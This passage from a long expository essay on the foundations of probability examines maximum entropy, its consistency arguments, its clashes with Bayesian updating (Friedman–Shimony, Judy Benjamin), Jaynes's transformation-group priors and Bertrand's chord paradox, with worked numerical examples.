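This is a good answer to the objection that maximum entropy is especially speculative. However, the usual model assumes independence explicitly, so people know to check it. In Jaynes's derivation, independence follows from the absence of any information connecting the tosses. Treating the tosses as independent would be a mistake for a coin with an unknown bias, because each toss is then evidence about the next.

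### Arguments from consistency

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson asked which rules for choosing a distribution always give the same answer when a problem can be solved in more than one way. Without relying on a measure of uncertainty, they concluded that only maximum entropy does, or its generalization for problems with a starting distribution.

*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) illustrates this kind of requirement with a three-floor building. Suppose we are told that 5 people are on the first floor and between 7 and 12 are on the other two floors together. If we then learn that the first floor has 7 people, our estimates for the other floors should not change, because the first-floor count is unrelated to the information about the other two.

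Shore and Johnson's most controversial condition concerned separate systems. Suppose we know only that each of two coins has a 0.6 probability of landing heads. Maximum entropy gives two heads a probability of 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, so the coins are independent. Minimizing the sum of the squares of the probabilities instead gives 0.35 for two heads, 0.25 for each mixed result and 0.15 for two tails. With these numbers, seeing the first coin land tails raises the probability of heads on the second from 0.6 to 0.625, although nothing we know connects the coins.

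Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that the proofs that maximum entropy is the only acceptable rule are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that a family of rules that maximize Rényi entropies satisfies the reasonable part of the proofs' conditions. One of these rules gives the same answers as minimizing the sum of squared probabilities. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) traces the error to Shore and Johnson's hidden assumption that separate information about two systems guarantees that the systems are independent.

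Independence seems a better default than a slight negative correlation that nobody mentioned. But it is still an assumption about the coins, and a poor one if both came from the same dishonest dealer. For this reason, *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) recommends a wider family of entropies for strongly correlated systems.

Trésor and his colleagues claim to have closed the gap. They require a rule to give the same answer to equivalent statements of a problem. This alone allows a broad class of rules, including Uffink's. They reach the usual rule only by adding two further requirements, the last of which is that the rule handle information about averages independently of information about the distribution. Their proof makes the extra assumption explicit, but someone who prefers one of the other rules can reject it.

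In 1968, Jaynes argued that any rival to entropy would have to reproduce its link with frequencies and its agreement with standard probability models, and he thought this impossible. The counting argument singles out entropy only if we treat the individual sequences as equally probable.

### Does it work in practice?

After several years of using the rule in physics and engineering, Jaynes also wrote that he had not yet found a case with discrete possibilities where it failed to give a useful and reasonable result. He applied it, for example, to a series of inventory decisions, where there was no experiment to repeat and no sample to analyse. As he added information at each stage, the range of possibilities narrowed, and the decisions agreed with common sense wherever common sense was enough to decide.

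Jaynes's example of an impurity in a crystal shows how much a prediction can depend on the information available. A foreign atom can sit at any of a row of positions x, and X-ray experiments show that the average of cos(kx), which indicates where such atoms tend to sit, has been 0.3. Jaynes wanted to estimate sin²(kx), which determines how likely the atom is to reflect a neutron. Maximum entropy gives 0.48, close to the 0.50 we would get with no data. The calculation also gives a standard deviation of 0.35, so the estimate is almost worthless. If the average had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

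The maximum entropy rule has had its greatest successes in the physics of heat. Jaynes explained them by the enormous number of ways in which the molecules of a gas can be arranged, which typically gives predictions a relative uncertainty of about one part in a trillion. A die has only six faces, so success with gases is weak evidence that the rule's probability of 0.347 for rolling a 6 is right.

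### How to divide the possibilities

Teddy Seidenfeld, an American philosopher of statistics, objected in the 1980s that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose somebody scratches an arrow on the 6 face, and we count a 6 with the arrow pointing roughly north and a 6 with it pointing roughly south as different results. The die now has seven possible results. The scratch shouldn't change the probability of any score, but if the expected score is still 4.5, maximum entropy raises the total probability of a 6 from 0.35 to 0.42 and lowers the probability of a 5 from 0.24 to 0.17.

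The natural repair is to give each possibility a weight m and maximize

H = −(p₁ log(p₁/m₁) + p₂ log(p₂/m₂) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/mₙ))

Giving each kind of 6 half the weight of the other faces restores the original answer. But those weights express a judgment that the six faces are alike and that each kind of 6 is half as probable as a face. Maximum entropy can't supply that judgment, because with no other information it gives probabilities proportional to the weights.

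Few people would dispute the weights for a die, but the weights for the building are harder to choose. Its three floors have 4, 3 and 2 rooms, and someone is in one of the rooms. The probability that the person is on the first floor is 4/9 if we treat the rooms alike and 1/3 if we treat the floors alike. Trésor and his colleagues prove that any rule meeting their conditions needs a set of weights, and that the weights must be equal if relabelling the parts makes no difference. But weights that are equal for the rooms are unequal for the floors, so we still have to decide which parts are interchangeable.

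### Continuous quantities

The problem is unavoidable when a quantity can take any value in a range. Suppose that a car took between one and two hours to drive 100 kilometres, and that we know nothing else about the trip. Its average speed was between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour. It seems natural to replace the sum in the formula for entropy with an integral and maximize

−∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

If x is the time, the maximum-entropy distribution is flat, and the probability that the drive took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If x is the speed, the distribution is also flat, but a drive of less than an hour and a half means a speed above about 67 kilometres per hour, which has probability 2/3. The same event gets two different probabilities, even though time and speed carry the same information.

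Jaynes pointed out that nobody had derived the integral from Shannon's conditions, which apply only to separate possibilities. To find the correct formula, he started with a set of separate points and let them become more and more numerous. The result is

−∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

where m(x), the reference measure, describes how densely the points lie around each value. Placing a point at every minute of driving time gives one measure, and placing a point at every kilometre per hour gives another. Once we have chosen m, we can switch between time and speed without changing the answer, because p and m change together and their ratio stays the same.

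The solution has the same form as before, with m(x) as an extra factor:

p(x) = m(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z

Here f is the function whose average we know. If we know only the range, the exponential drops out and p(x) is proportional to m(x). So m(x) is the prior for someone who knows only the range, and we need it before we can use maximum entropy. Jaynes called this the rule's shortcoming and proposed finding m(x) from the symmetries of the problem.

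## Does maximum entropy agree with Bayes's theorem?

Choosing a reference measure for a die is easy, because nearly everyone would weight its six faces equally. Even for a die, though, Jaynes's robot has two ways of responding to information. It can use Bayes's theorem to revise its probabilities when it learns that something happened, and it can choose the distribution with the greatest entropy that fits when it learns an expected value. If both methods describe what the same information supports, they should never give different answers to the same problem, but from 1971 several critics argued that they do.

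### Learning that something happened

Suppose somebody rolls a die and tells us only that the result was odd. If we started with 1/6 for each face, Bayes's theorem gives 1/3 each to 1, 3 and 5. We can also treat the news as a constraint that the probability of an odd result is 1. Of all the distributions that satisfy this constraint, the one with the greatest entropy also gives 1/3 to each odd face. Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) showed that the two methods agree in cases like this, where we start from equal probabilities and each constraint only fixes the probability of some event at 0 or 1.

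The agreement extends to unequal starting probabilities if we maximize entropy relative to them. Suppose a loaded die gives 1, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If we learn that the roll was odd, both methods change these to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The physicist Ariel Caticha therefore treats both methods as special cases of one rule, that new information should change our probabilities as little as possible. He defends this rule against the critics in *Entropic Inference* (Caticha 2012).

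### An odd roll

Maximum entropy and Bayes's theorem can conflict when one piece of information is an expected value and the other is an event. Suppose we know that the expected score of a die is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. We then learn that the roll was odd. Bayes's theorem gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, and the expected score falls from 3.5 to 3.

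If we instead maximize entropy under both constraints, the probabilities rise by the same factor r from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. The expected score must still be 3.5, so 3r² − r − 5 = 0 and r is about 1.468. The probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 are then 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. Maximum entropy favours the 5 because we still hold the expected score at 3.5 after the news has ruled out the 4 and the 6.

Whether we should keep the expected value at 3.5 depends on what the 3.5 was an average of. Suppose a thousand rolls averaged 3.5, and somebody picks one of them at random and tells us that it was odd. The expected value of that roll can differ from 3.5, since the other 999 can make up the difference, and the right probability for each odd face is 1/3. Suppose instead that all thousand rolls were odd and that they averaged 3.5. Then there must have been more 5s than 1s, and if we thought all sequences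 of rolls equally probable to begin with, the right probabilities for 1, 3 and 5 are very close to 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. We can get both answers by applying Bayes's theorem to sequences of a thousand rolls.

Jaynes's defenders can therefore say that Seidenfeld's calculation misuses maximum entropy by keeping an expected value after new information has made it out of date. I think this is right, but the rule of maximum entropy doesn't specify when to drop a constraint. One way to handle this, from Foley and Scharfenaker's *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024), is to let expected values restrict the prior, exactly or within some tolerance, and to bring in direct observations through the likelihood. The expected value of 3.5 then fixes our starting probabilities, and learning that the roll was odd changes them to 1/3 for each odd number.

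### Friedman and Shimony's argument

Using the methods for separate tasks doesn't remove a more general difficulty, which the philosophers Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published in 1971. They relied on the fact that a prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is. With the box of ten coins, the probability that the drawn coin has two heads is 0.1. One toss will come up heads with probability 0.55, raising the probability of two heads to about 0.18, or come up tails, reducing it to 0. The average is about 0.55 × 0.18, or 0.1 again.

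Someone who knows only that a die has six faces gives each face a probability of 1/6 by maximum entropy. If this person then learns the expected score, maximum entropy gives face i a probability proportional to x^i, where x is the ratio of each face's probability to that of the face before it. Before the person learns the score, the average of these probabilities over all the values of x they might learn must be 1/6 for every face.

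Compare the outer faces, 1 and 6, with the middle faces, 3 and 4. The difference between the probabilities of the two pairs has the same sign as

x + x⁶ − x³ − x⁴ = x(1 − x²)(1 − x³)

Both brackets are positive if x is less than 1 and negative if x is greater than 1, so their product is positive in either case. The outer pair is therefore more probable than the middle pair unless x is exactly 1 and the expected score is 3.5. For an expected score of 4.5, the outer pair has probability 0.40 and the middle pair 0.28.

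Before learning the expected score, however, the person gives each pair probability 1/3, so the differences must average to zero. Since the differences are never negative, they must all be zero, except in cases with probability zero. So a person who knows nothing about the die must be certain that its expected score is 3.5.

Maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes's theorem if you aren't certain which expected score you will learn. Suppose you think it equally likely that you will learn that a die's expected score is 2.5 or 4.5. Averaging the two maximum entropy distributions gives the six faces probabilities of 0.20, 0.16, 0.14, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20. According to Bayes's theorem, those should be your probabilities now, but maximum entropy gives you 1/6 for each face.

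The original proof covered systems in which one of the possible values equals their mean, such as a seven-sided die, where the mean is 4. Learning the expected score of that die can only lower the probability of a 4 or leave it at 1/7. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, remarks that a probability was too high to begin with if evidence could lower it but never raise it. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, extended the proof to any three or more different values, which includes an ordinary die, where no face equals the mean of 3.5.

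### Is the certainty acceptable?

Jaynes's defenders first tried to show that the certainty was harmless. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, pointed out that "the expected score is 3.5" leads to the same distribution as "I have no reason to choose one face over another", and concluded that the two statements are equivalent. Friedman replied that they are equivalent only if one already accepts Jaynes's rule, which seems correct. Someone who has seen a thousand rolls average 3.5 and someone who has never seen the die will both assign probability 1/6 to each face on the next roll, but if the next five rolls are all 6s, the second person should suspect a biased die much sooner.

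Gage and Hestenes argued that the certainty follows from the uniform distribution itself. If each face has probability 1/6, arithmetic gives an expected score of 3.5, so the person already knows it. But the arithmetic gives only the expected score on the person's present information. Friedman objected that if the arithmetic also made it certain that the expected score would still be 3.5 later, no evidence could ever change an expected value.

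The physicist Art Hobson accepted that the long-run average of the rolls would certainly be 3.5, assuming that the person's information does not link one roll to another. He thought this reasonable because the conclusion was certain only relative to that information. If the die turned out to be weighted, the prediction would fail because the information had been incomplete.

Shimony answered by considering the die's centre of mass, which must lie somewhere inside the die. If it is nearer to one face, the opposite face will come up more often, and nearly every position away from the centre would make the long-run average differ from 3.5. Someone certain of 3.5 must therefore give probability zero to almost every possible position, which seems inconsistent with claiming to know nothing about the die. If Hobson conceded that using the same die links the rolls, his own theorem would no longer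 apply, but Friedman and Shimony's argument would be unaffected because they had not assumed that the rolls were unlinked. Shimony added that having no information about a link between rolls is not evidence that there isn't one.

### Jaynes's answer

In his 1978 paper *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, Jaynes took a different view. We use Bayes's theorem to condition on events, such as "the roll was odd". "The expected score is 4.5" is a statement about a probability distribution. It isn't an event in the space of six outcomes or of sequences of outcomes, so it has no prior probability and we can't condition on it with Bayes's theorem. The average of a thousand rolls is an event in the space of sequences of a thousand rolls, so we should condition on it. Jaynes denied that this average could serve as a constraint on a single roll.

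This answer blocks the argument, because Friedman and Shimony's average over possible expected scores needs a probability for each of them. It also fits Jaynes's view that a probability isn't a fact about the die that somebody could discover. But "My friend will tell me that the expected score is 4.5" is an ordinary event, and I can give it a probability. If I plan to adopt the maximum entropy distribution when I hear the news, the average of the distributions I might adopt should still equal my present one, so the argument applies again.

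Seidenfeld also showed that no exchangeable Bayesian model makes the predictions of maximum entropy if we take the 4.5 to be the average of past rolls, as Jaynes's own puzzle does. (A model is exchangeable if the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its results.) The simplest case is a single past roll. If it was a 1, maximum entropy makes another 1 certain, so the sequence "1, then 3" has probability zero. If it was a 3, maximum entropy gives a 1 on the next roll a probability of 0.25, so the sequence "3, then 1" has probability 1/6 × 0.25, or about 0.04. Hardly anyone would think that the order of two rolls matters so much.

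### Where exact expected values come from

If an expected value is not an observed average, anyone using maximum entropy has to get it from somewhere else. Jos Uffink points out in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that there are ways to turn data into a constraint besides the usual one, and that the choice of method is crucial to whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalization.

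Friedman had already noted that no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. Using a range instead doesn't help much. If we know only that the expected score is between 4 and 5, maximum entropy picks the distribution whose expected score is exactly 4, because that end of the range is nearer to 3.5. If we know that it is between 3.4 and 4.9, maximum entropy gives every face 1/6, as if we had learned nothing.

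Bayesians don't generally expect the future to match the past average exactly. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* makes this point about Laplace's rule of succession, the formula Ruth used when the stranger's coin landed heads three times. Her probability of heads was 0.80, although the observed share was 1.

Caticha accepts the criticism, but blames the way people use maximum entropy. He says that sample averages are data and expected values are not. If we have recorded a set of rolls, we can calculate the average of the scores, but also of their squares and cubes, and the data don't determine which of these to use as a constraint. The method therefore can't start from data alone, but it can start if we know that some quantity is relevant, even if we don't know its expected value. Caticha thinks this is the normal situation in physics,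 where the expected energy of a gas matters but nobody knows exactly what it is.

He then treats the expected value as unknown and estimates it from data by Bayes's theorem. For the die, we assume as before that the probability of face i is proportional to e^(λi), but give λ a prior, say a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After a single roll of 6, the most probable value of λ gives an expected score of about 4.5, whereas the usual constraint rule gives 6. The estimate is the observed average plus a correction that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rolls, so after a thousand rolls the two rules give practically the same estimate.

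This suggests a reply to Friedman and Shimony. Someone who knows that the die can be faulty only by favouring high or low numbers should not give each face 1/6. Since they don't know which way it leans, they should give 1 and 6 higher probabilities than the other faces, and their probabilities for all six faces will equal the average of the distributions they might reach. Only a person with no reason to single out the score should start with 1/6 each, and that person would not be expecting to learn about x. The reply works for a physicist who knows in advance that energy is what matters. It is less helpful for someone who just happens to hear an expected score. Caticha allows that person to use the expected score as a constraint, but with no guarantee that the predictions will be good.

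### Judy Benjamin in the swamp

People sometimes do receive a probability directly from someone who knows more. In 1981 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used such a case to argue against maximum entropy. A soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost on a military exercise. Half of the land belongs to her own Blue army and half to the Red army, and each half consists of a headquarters area and a second company area. She assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. Then an officer tells her by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area.

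The message says nothing about whether Judy is in Red territory, so most people think her probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 1/2. But if she chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy relative to her old one, that probability rises to 0.533, and the probabilities of the two Red quarters become 0.350 and 0.117.

This happens because moving to 3 to 1 odds within Red territory lowers entropy in proportion to the probability that she is there, so making Red less probable reduces the loss. Judy therefore knows before the officer reports that any odds except even ones will make her more confident that she is in Blue territory. Friedman and Shimony raised the same problem, and Seidenfeld proved that their objection applies in general to learning new odds between two mutually exclusive events.

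There is an argument for the 0.533. Suppose the officer had told Judy that she was certainly not in the Red second company area. Conditionalization would then raise the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3. As the reported odds become more extreme, maximum entropy moves the probability of Blue smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas somebody who insists on 1/2 for all other odds has to jump to 2/3 when the report becomes certain.

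But the probability Judy should give Blue depends on how the officer learned the odds. If the officer knows only that helicopters entering Red territory drop three people in four in the headquarters area, Blue should stay at 1/2. Suppose instead that a scout has searched the Red second company area without finding Judy, and that such a search misses a person one time in three. Bayes's theorem then gives odds of 3 to 1 within Red territory and a probability of 0.6 for Blue. Or suppose someone has found a boot print that is three times as likely if Judy is in the Red headquarters area as if she is in any other quarter. The odds within Red territory are again 3 to 1, but Blue falls to 1/3. So the same message can raise the probability of Blue, lower it or leave it unchanged. The figure of 0.533 is a compromise for someone who can't think of any explanation for the message, and Judy could do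 better by considering the likely ones.

### Maximum entropy as an approximation

We can treat the die in the same way, by starting with a prior for its long-run frequencies and applying Bayes's theorem to the reported average. The answer depends on the prior. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, consider a three-sided die that has averaged 2 over many rolls. Maximum entropy gives each face 1/3. But the average shows only that 1 and 3 came up equally often, so each of them can have any share up to 1/2, with the rest going to 2. If we thought all sets of long-run frequencies equally probable beforehand, the expected shares of 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

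Neapolitan and Jiang think this is the more reasonable answer for a die from a novelty shop, and that 1/3 is better for a die from a reputable supplier of gambling equipment. Suppose our confidence in the second die is equivalent to having already seen each face 50 times. Bayes's theorem then gives the face with 2 spots a probability of about 0.336 after a long series of throws averaging 2, nearly the maximum entropy answer of 1/3.

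Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, identifies a prior that leads to maximum entropy in general. This prior makes the long-run frequencies about as uncertain as the shares in L rolls of a fair die, so the probability of a set of frequencies falls off roughly as e^(−LD), where D is the amount by which their entropy falls short of the maximum. Suppose we learn the average of N rolls. If N is much larger than L, the long-run frequencies must very nearly have that average. If L is also large, almost all the remaining probability is on those with the greatest entropy, so Bayes's theorem gives approximately the maximum entropy distribution for the next roll. If L is instead much larger than N, we were so sure that the die was fair that learning the average barely changes our probabilities from 1/6.

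The model is exchangeable and gives sensible answers for small samples, where maximum entropy does not. Suppose two rolls averaged 5. Neither can have been a 1, because the other would then have been a 9. The maximum entropy distribution for an expected score of 5 nevertheless gives 1 a probability of 0.02. It also gives 6 a probability of 0.48, which is far too high for the next roll, since two rolls are little evidence of a loaded die. Porta Mana would still give each face 1/6.

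Jaynes's puzzle was about predicting the next roll, but Porta Mana complains that most derivations of maximum entropy address only a different problem, guessing one of the rolls that produced the average. The counting argument, for example, gives 0.347 as the probability that a roll picked from among those that averaged 4.5 was a 6. If we know that the die is fair, the probability of a 6 on the next roll is still 1/6.

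Friedman and Shimony's conclusion also partly holds in this model. With L at 50, our prior for the long-run average is centred on 3.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so an average of 4.5 would be more than four standard deviations away. We don't have to be certain beforehand that the average will be 3.5, but the better maximum entropy works as an approximation, the closer to certain we must have been.

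Porta Mana prefers this model to the kind that Caticha uses, in which the probabilities always have the form e^(λi). That form implies that the average score is all we need to know about past rolls. If we also learned the share of 3s and 4s, as Jaynes did for Wolf's die, our predictions would not change, and we would have to abandon the model to use this information. In the exchangeable model, we can condition on it.

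Porta Mana denies that maximum entropy is a principle, because the result depends on choosing a particular prior. One can try to justify that prior by another argument from entropy, but that argument doesn't determine L or the reference distribution on which the prior is centred. Someone who hears that a thousand rolls averaged 4.5 must therefore decide separately how confident they were beforehand that the die was fair.

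## Assigning probabilities from complete ignorance: symmetry

Maximum entropy and Bayes's theorem both need a distribution to start from. Suppose we know only what kind of quantity we are dealing with, such as a length or a rate. Jaynes called the prior for this situation an ignorance prior, and he thought the symmetries of a problem could determine it. His method was an attempt to repair a much older rule.

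### Equal probabilities for what?

The older rule is to give equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. Bernoulli and Laplace relied on it, and Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921. It gives each face of an unfamiliar die a probability of 1/6. But it gives conflicting answers when we can list the possibilities in more than one way, as with the person in the three-floor building, whose possible locations we could list by floor or by room.

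For the building, we might insist on the finest division and list the rooms, but a quantity that varies continuously has no finest division. The blog post *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus* works through van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. If we treat equal ranges of length alike, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. Cubes that small have faces with an area of at most 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, so treating equal ranges of area alike gives 1/4. Their volume is at most 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8, so treating equal ranges of volume alike gives 1/8.

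Many writers concluded that the principle was worthless. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied that they could not do without it. Everyone who calculates the odds of a poker hand assumes that all deals are equally likely. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell had no data on how often gas molecules have particular positions and speeds, but he predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which arrangements to treat as equally possible. His result seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

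Jaynes thought the principle of indifference had failed where people applied it to events, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible. He proposed applying it to problems instead, so that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same information. In poker, the rules don't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so if the problem has a definite answer, it can't depend on that order. Rearranging the deck therefore gives an equivalent problem, and Jaynes called a set of such changes a transformation group. The calculation is the same as before, but now we have a reason for treating the deals as equally likely.

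### Two clocks

Telephone calls arrive at an office at a steady average rate λ, about which we know nothing. Jaynes imagines two observers whose watches run at different speeds. If the second observer's minute lasts q times as long as the first's, a rate of λ for the first observer is a rate of qλ for the second.

Let the first observer's prior density be f and the second's g. Both describe the same calls, so they must give the same probability to the same small range of rates:

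f(λ) dλ = g(qλ) q dλ

This much is bookkeeping and would be true whatever the observers knew. The symmetry enters when Jaynes says that both are completely ignorant of the time scale, so they are in the same state of knowledge and f and g must be the same function. Then

f(λ) = q f(qλ)

for every q. Setting λ to 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the prior density is proportional to 1/λ.

This prior gives the same probability to a rate between 1 and 2 calls a minute as to one between 2 and 4, or between 100 and 200. The doublings never end in either direction, so the total is infinite and the prior is improper. If other information limits the range, the trouble with changing variables disappears in cases like the car that took between one and two hours to drive 100 kilometres. A density proportional to 1/time makes the probability of a drive shorter than an hour and a half log 1.5 / log 2, or about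 0.585, and a density proportional to 1/speed gives the same figure. This kind of prior also solves the cube factory problem if we know the smallest size the factory makes, because edges, areas and volumes all lead to the same probabilities.

Jeffreys had recommended this prior in the 1930s for any quantity that must be positive, because it keeps its form when we replace the quantity with a power of it. Jaynes thought this was the wrong reason, because we can relabel any quantity so that its values are all positive, even one for which a flat prior is right. The prior suits λ because λ has a scale and we don't know it.

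Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, objects that the observers in the derivation are not in the same state of knowledge, since they know how their units are related. An observer who counts calls per minute and one who counts calls per second both know that the first figure will be 60 times the second. Jaynes can reply that this makes no difference to what they know about the calls. That is plausible, but it is a judgment and not a perfect symmetry.

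The other weak point is the demand that f and g be exactly the same function. When a prior has an infinite total, multiplying it by a constant changes no conclusion, so we can only require that f and g be proportional. Any power of λ meets that requirement. For example, two observers with flat priors would agree, whatever their units, that a rate between 2 and 4 is twice as probable as one between 1 and 2. To get back to 1/λ we need a further symmetry, which seems reasonable but is an extra assumption. If we are as ignorant of the average wait between calls, which is 1/λ, as we are of the rate, the prior should have the same form for both. The only power with this property is 1/λ.

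The same reasoning gives a prior for measurements. Suppose that an instrument's readings scatter around an unknown value μ, and that σ, the typical size of the scatter, is also unknown. If we know nothing about either, then moving the zero of the scale by b and changing the unit by a factor a should leave us with an equivalent problem, so

f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ)

The solution is a density proportional to 1/σ, which is flat in μ. If only the change of unit leaves the problem unchanged, the prior can be 1/σ multiplied by any function of μ.

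Jaynes admitted that nobody is completely ignorant. Moving the origin from St Louis to the Andromeda nebula does not turn an earthly problem into an equivalent one, and neither does changing the scale from an atom to a galaxy. The symmetries therefore hold only over a limited range of shifts and rescalings, and he thought the resulting priors were best used as reference measures for maximum entropy.

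### A jar in the laboratory

A chemist finds an unlabelled jar and has no idea whether the compound in it dissolves in water. One small sample dissolves. According to Jaynes, the chemist will at once infer that all of it dissolves. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ruth used for the stranger's coin, gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves and about 2 percent that the next hundred all do.

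Laplace's rule follows from treating every value of θ, the unknown probability of success, as equally likely. Jaynes wanted to find out what complete ignorance of θ would look like instead. He imagined a large population of people with different opinions about whether a trial will succeed, because each has read a different newspaper. Then they all receive the same new piece of evidence, and each uses Bayes's theorem. If the evidence is a times as probable given success as given failure, everyone's odds are multiplied by a:

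θ′/(1 − θ′) = a × θ/(1 − θ)

Jaynes says that a population is in total confusion if new evidence changes every individual's mind but never the overall spread of opinion.

Suppose that a is 3. Someone at 0.25 moves to 0.5, someone at 0.5 moves to 0.75, and someone at 0.75 moves to 0.9. The people who were between 0.25 and 0.5 are now between 0.5 and 0.75. For the spread to stay the same, they must be as numerous as the people they replaced, who have moved to between 0.75 and 0.9 and must in turn be as numerous as those who were there. Every such step adds the same amount, log 3, to the logarithm of the odds. So the population must be spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, and for θ itself this gives a density proportional to

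1/[θ(1 − θ)]

Jaynes then returns from the imaginary population to a single statistician, who uses this density as a prior. This prior puts far more weight near 0 and 1 than Laplace's flat prior does. After r successes in n trials, with at least one success and one failure, the probability of success on the next trial is r/n, which corresponds to k = 0 in the formula that Ruth and Martin used. After a single success, nearly all the weight is at θ = 1, as the chemist's inference requires.

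The people in this population are less confused than they look, because they all agree about a. People who have read different newspapers often disagree about how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a question, so the same evidence can move two of them in opposite directions, as the report of the unsafe bridge did.

The jar is also a doubtful test of ignorance. Chemists know that samples of one pure compound nearly always behave alike. If a jar held pebbles from an unfamiliar beach and the first was grey, nobody would conclude that all of them were grey, but the prior treats the two jars the same way. The chemist's inference is good because it draws on knowledge of chemistry, which the population's confusion doesn't represent.

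Updating the new prior, 1/[θ(1 − θ)], on one success and one failure gives Laplace's flat prior. Jaynes concluded that the flat prior is right for someone who knows that both results are physically possible, and the new prior for someone who doesn't know even that. A coin with two different faces can land either way, so for someone who knows only this, Jaynes's answer after three heads is Ruth's 0.80, and Martin's 0.57 needs further information to support it. However, knowing that both results are possible is not the same as having seen each of them once, since someone who has seen one head and ten tails also knows that both are possible.

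### A random chord

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. If we draw a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

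- If the distance of the midpoint from the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If each end of the chord is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the probability is 1/3.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, and most later writers agreed. Jaynes found only one writer willing to choose an answer, the French mathematician Émile Borel, who gave no proof.

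Jaynes pictured the chord as the result of tossing a long straw onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on either.

Take the size first. Draw a smaller circle with the same centre. A straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one, and the two chords have the same midpoint. Let G(x) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius from the centre. If the smaller circle has a times the radius of the larger, the straws that cross it are those with midpoints inside it, and the share of these that lie within a fraction x of its own radius is G(ax)/G(a). The two circles pose the same problem, so this share must equal G(x):

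G(ax) = G(a) × G(x)

Only powers satisfy this equation, so G(x) = x^q for some positive q, and the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. The answer 1/2 has q = 1, and 1/4 has q = 2. The distribution that gives 1/3 isn't a power. If the ends of the chords are spread evenly around one circle, a third of the chords are long, but of those that cross a circle half the size with the same centre, about 48 percent are long for that smaller circle.

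The requirement that the circle's position not matter determines q. If q is 2, the straws that point north are sparse near the centre of the circle and denser towards its edges. If we move the circle a little to the east, the sparse region is no longer in the middle, so the distribution of chords changes. The distribution stays the same only if the straws are equally dense at every distance from the centre, so q must be 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes pointed out that this argument would have been enough without the one about size, but he still had to check that the two agreed, since otherwise the problem would have had no solution.

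Jaynes also tested the result with Charles Tyler by standing and tossing broom straws onto a circle 5 inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten groups by length, and the counts fitted the prediction "with an embarrassingly low value of chi-squared", a standard measure of misfit. Jaynes argued that we should expect the same fit from anyone with ordinary skill. To get any other distribution, a person would have to toss the straws so that circles in slightly different places received different patterns of chords, and someone who can't be sure of hitting the circle doesn't have that much control.

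### Other ways to choose a chord

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. Jaynes's argument compares the chords that the same straw cuts from two different circles. This makes sense for straws, but Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle, and nothing in his question implies that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses one in every other circle the line crosses. Shackel therefore rejects Jaynes's claim that picturing straws did "no violence to the problem".

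Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries Jaynes used. Suppose we throw a dart at the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it was, but the chord through it changes. Invariance now requires the darts to be uniformly dense per unit of area, so q is 2 and the answer is 1/4. The same symmetry has a different mathematical consequence for darts than for straws because a dart fixes a point and a straw fixes a line.

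Drory derives the answer 1/3 by imagining someone who stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, walks in the direction it points until they reach the circumference, then spins the needle again and draws a line along it. Only the angles matter, so enlarging the circle or moving it before the start does not change the result. The remaining symmetry is that the person may be facing any way at each spin, which makes both angles uniform.

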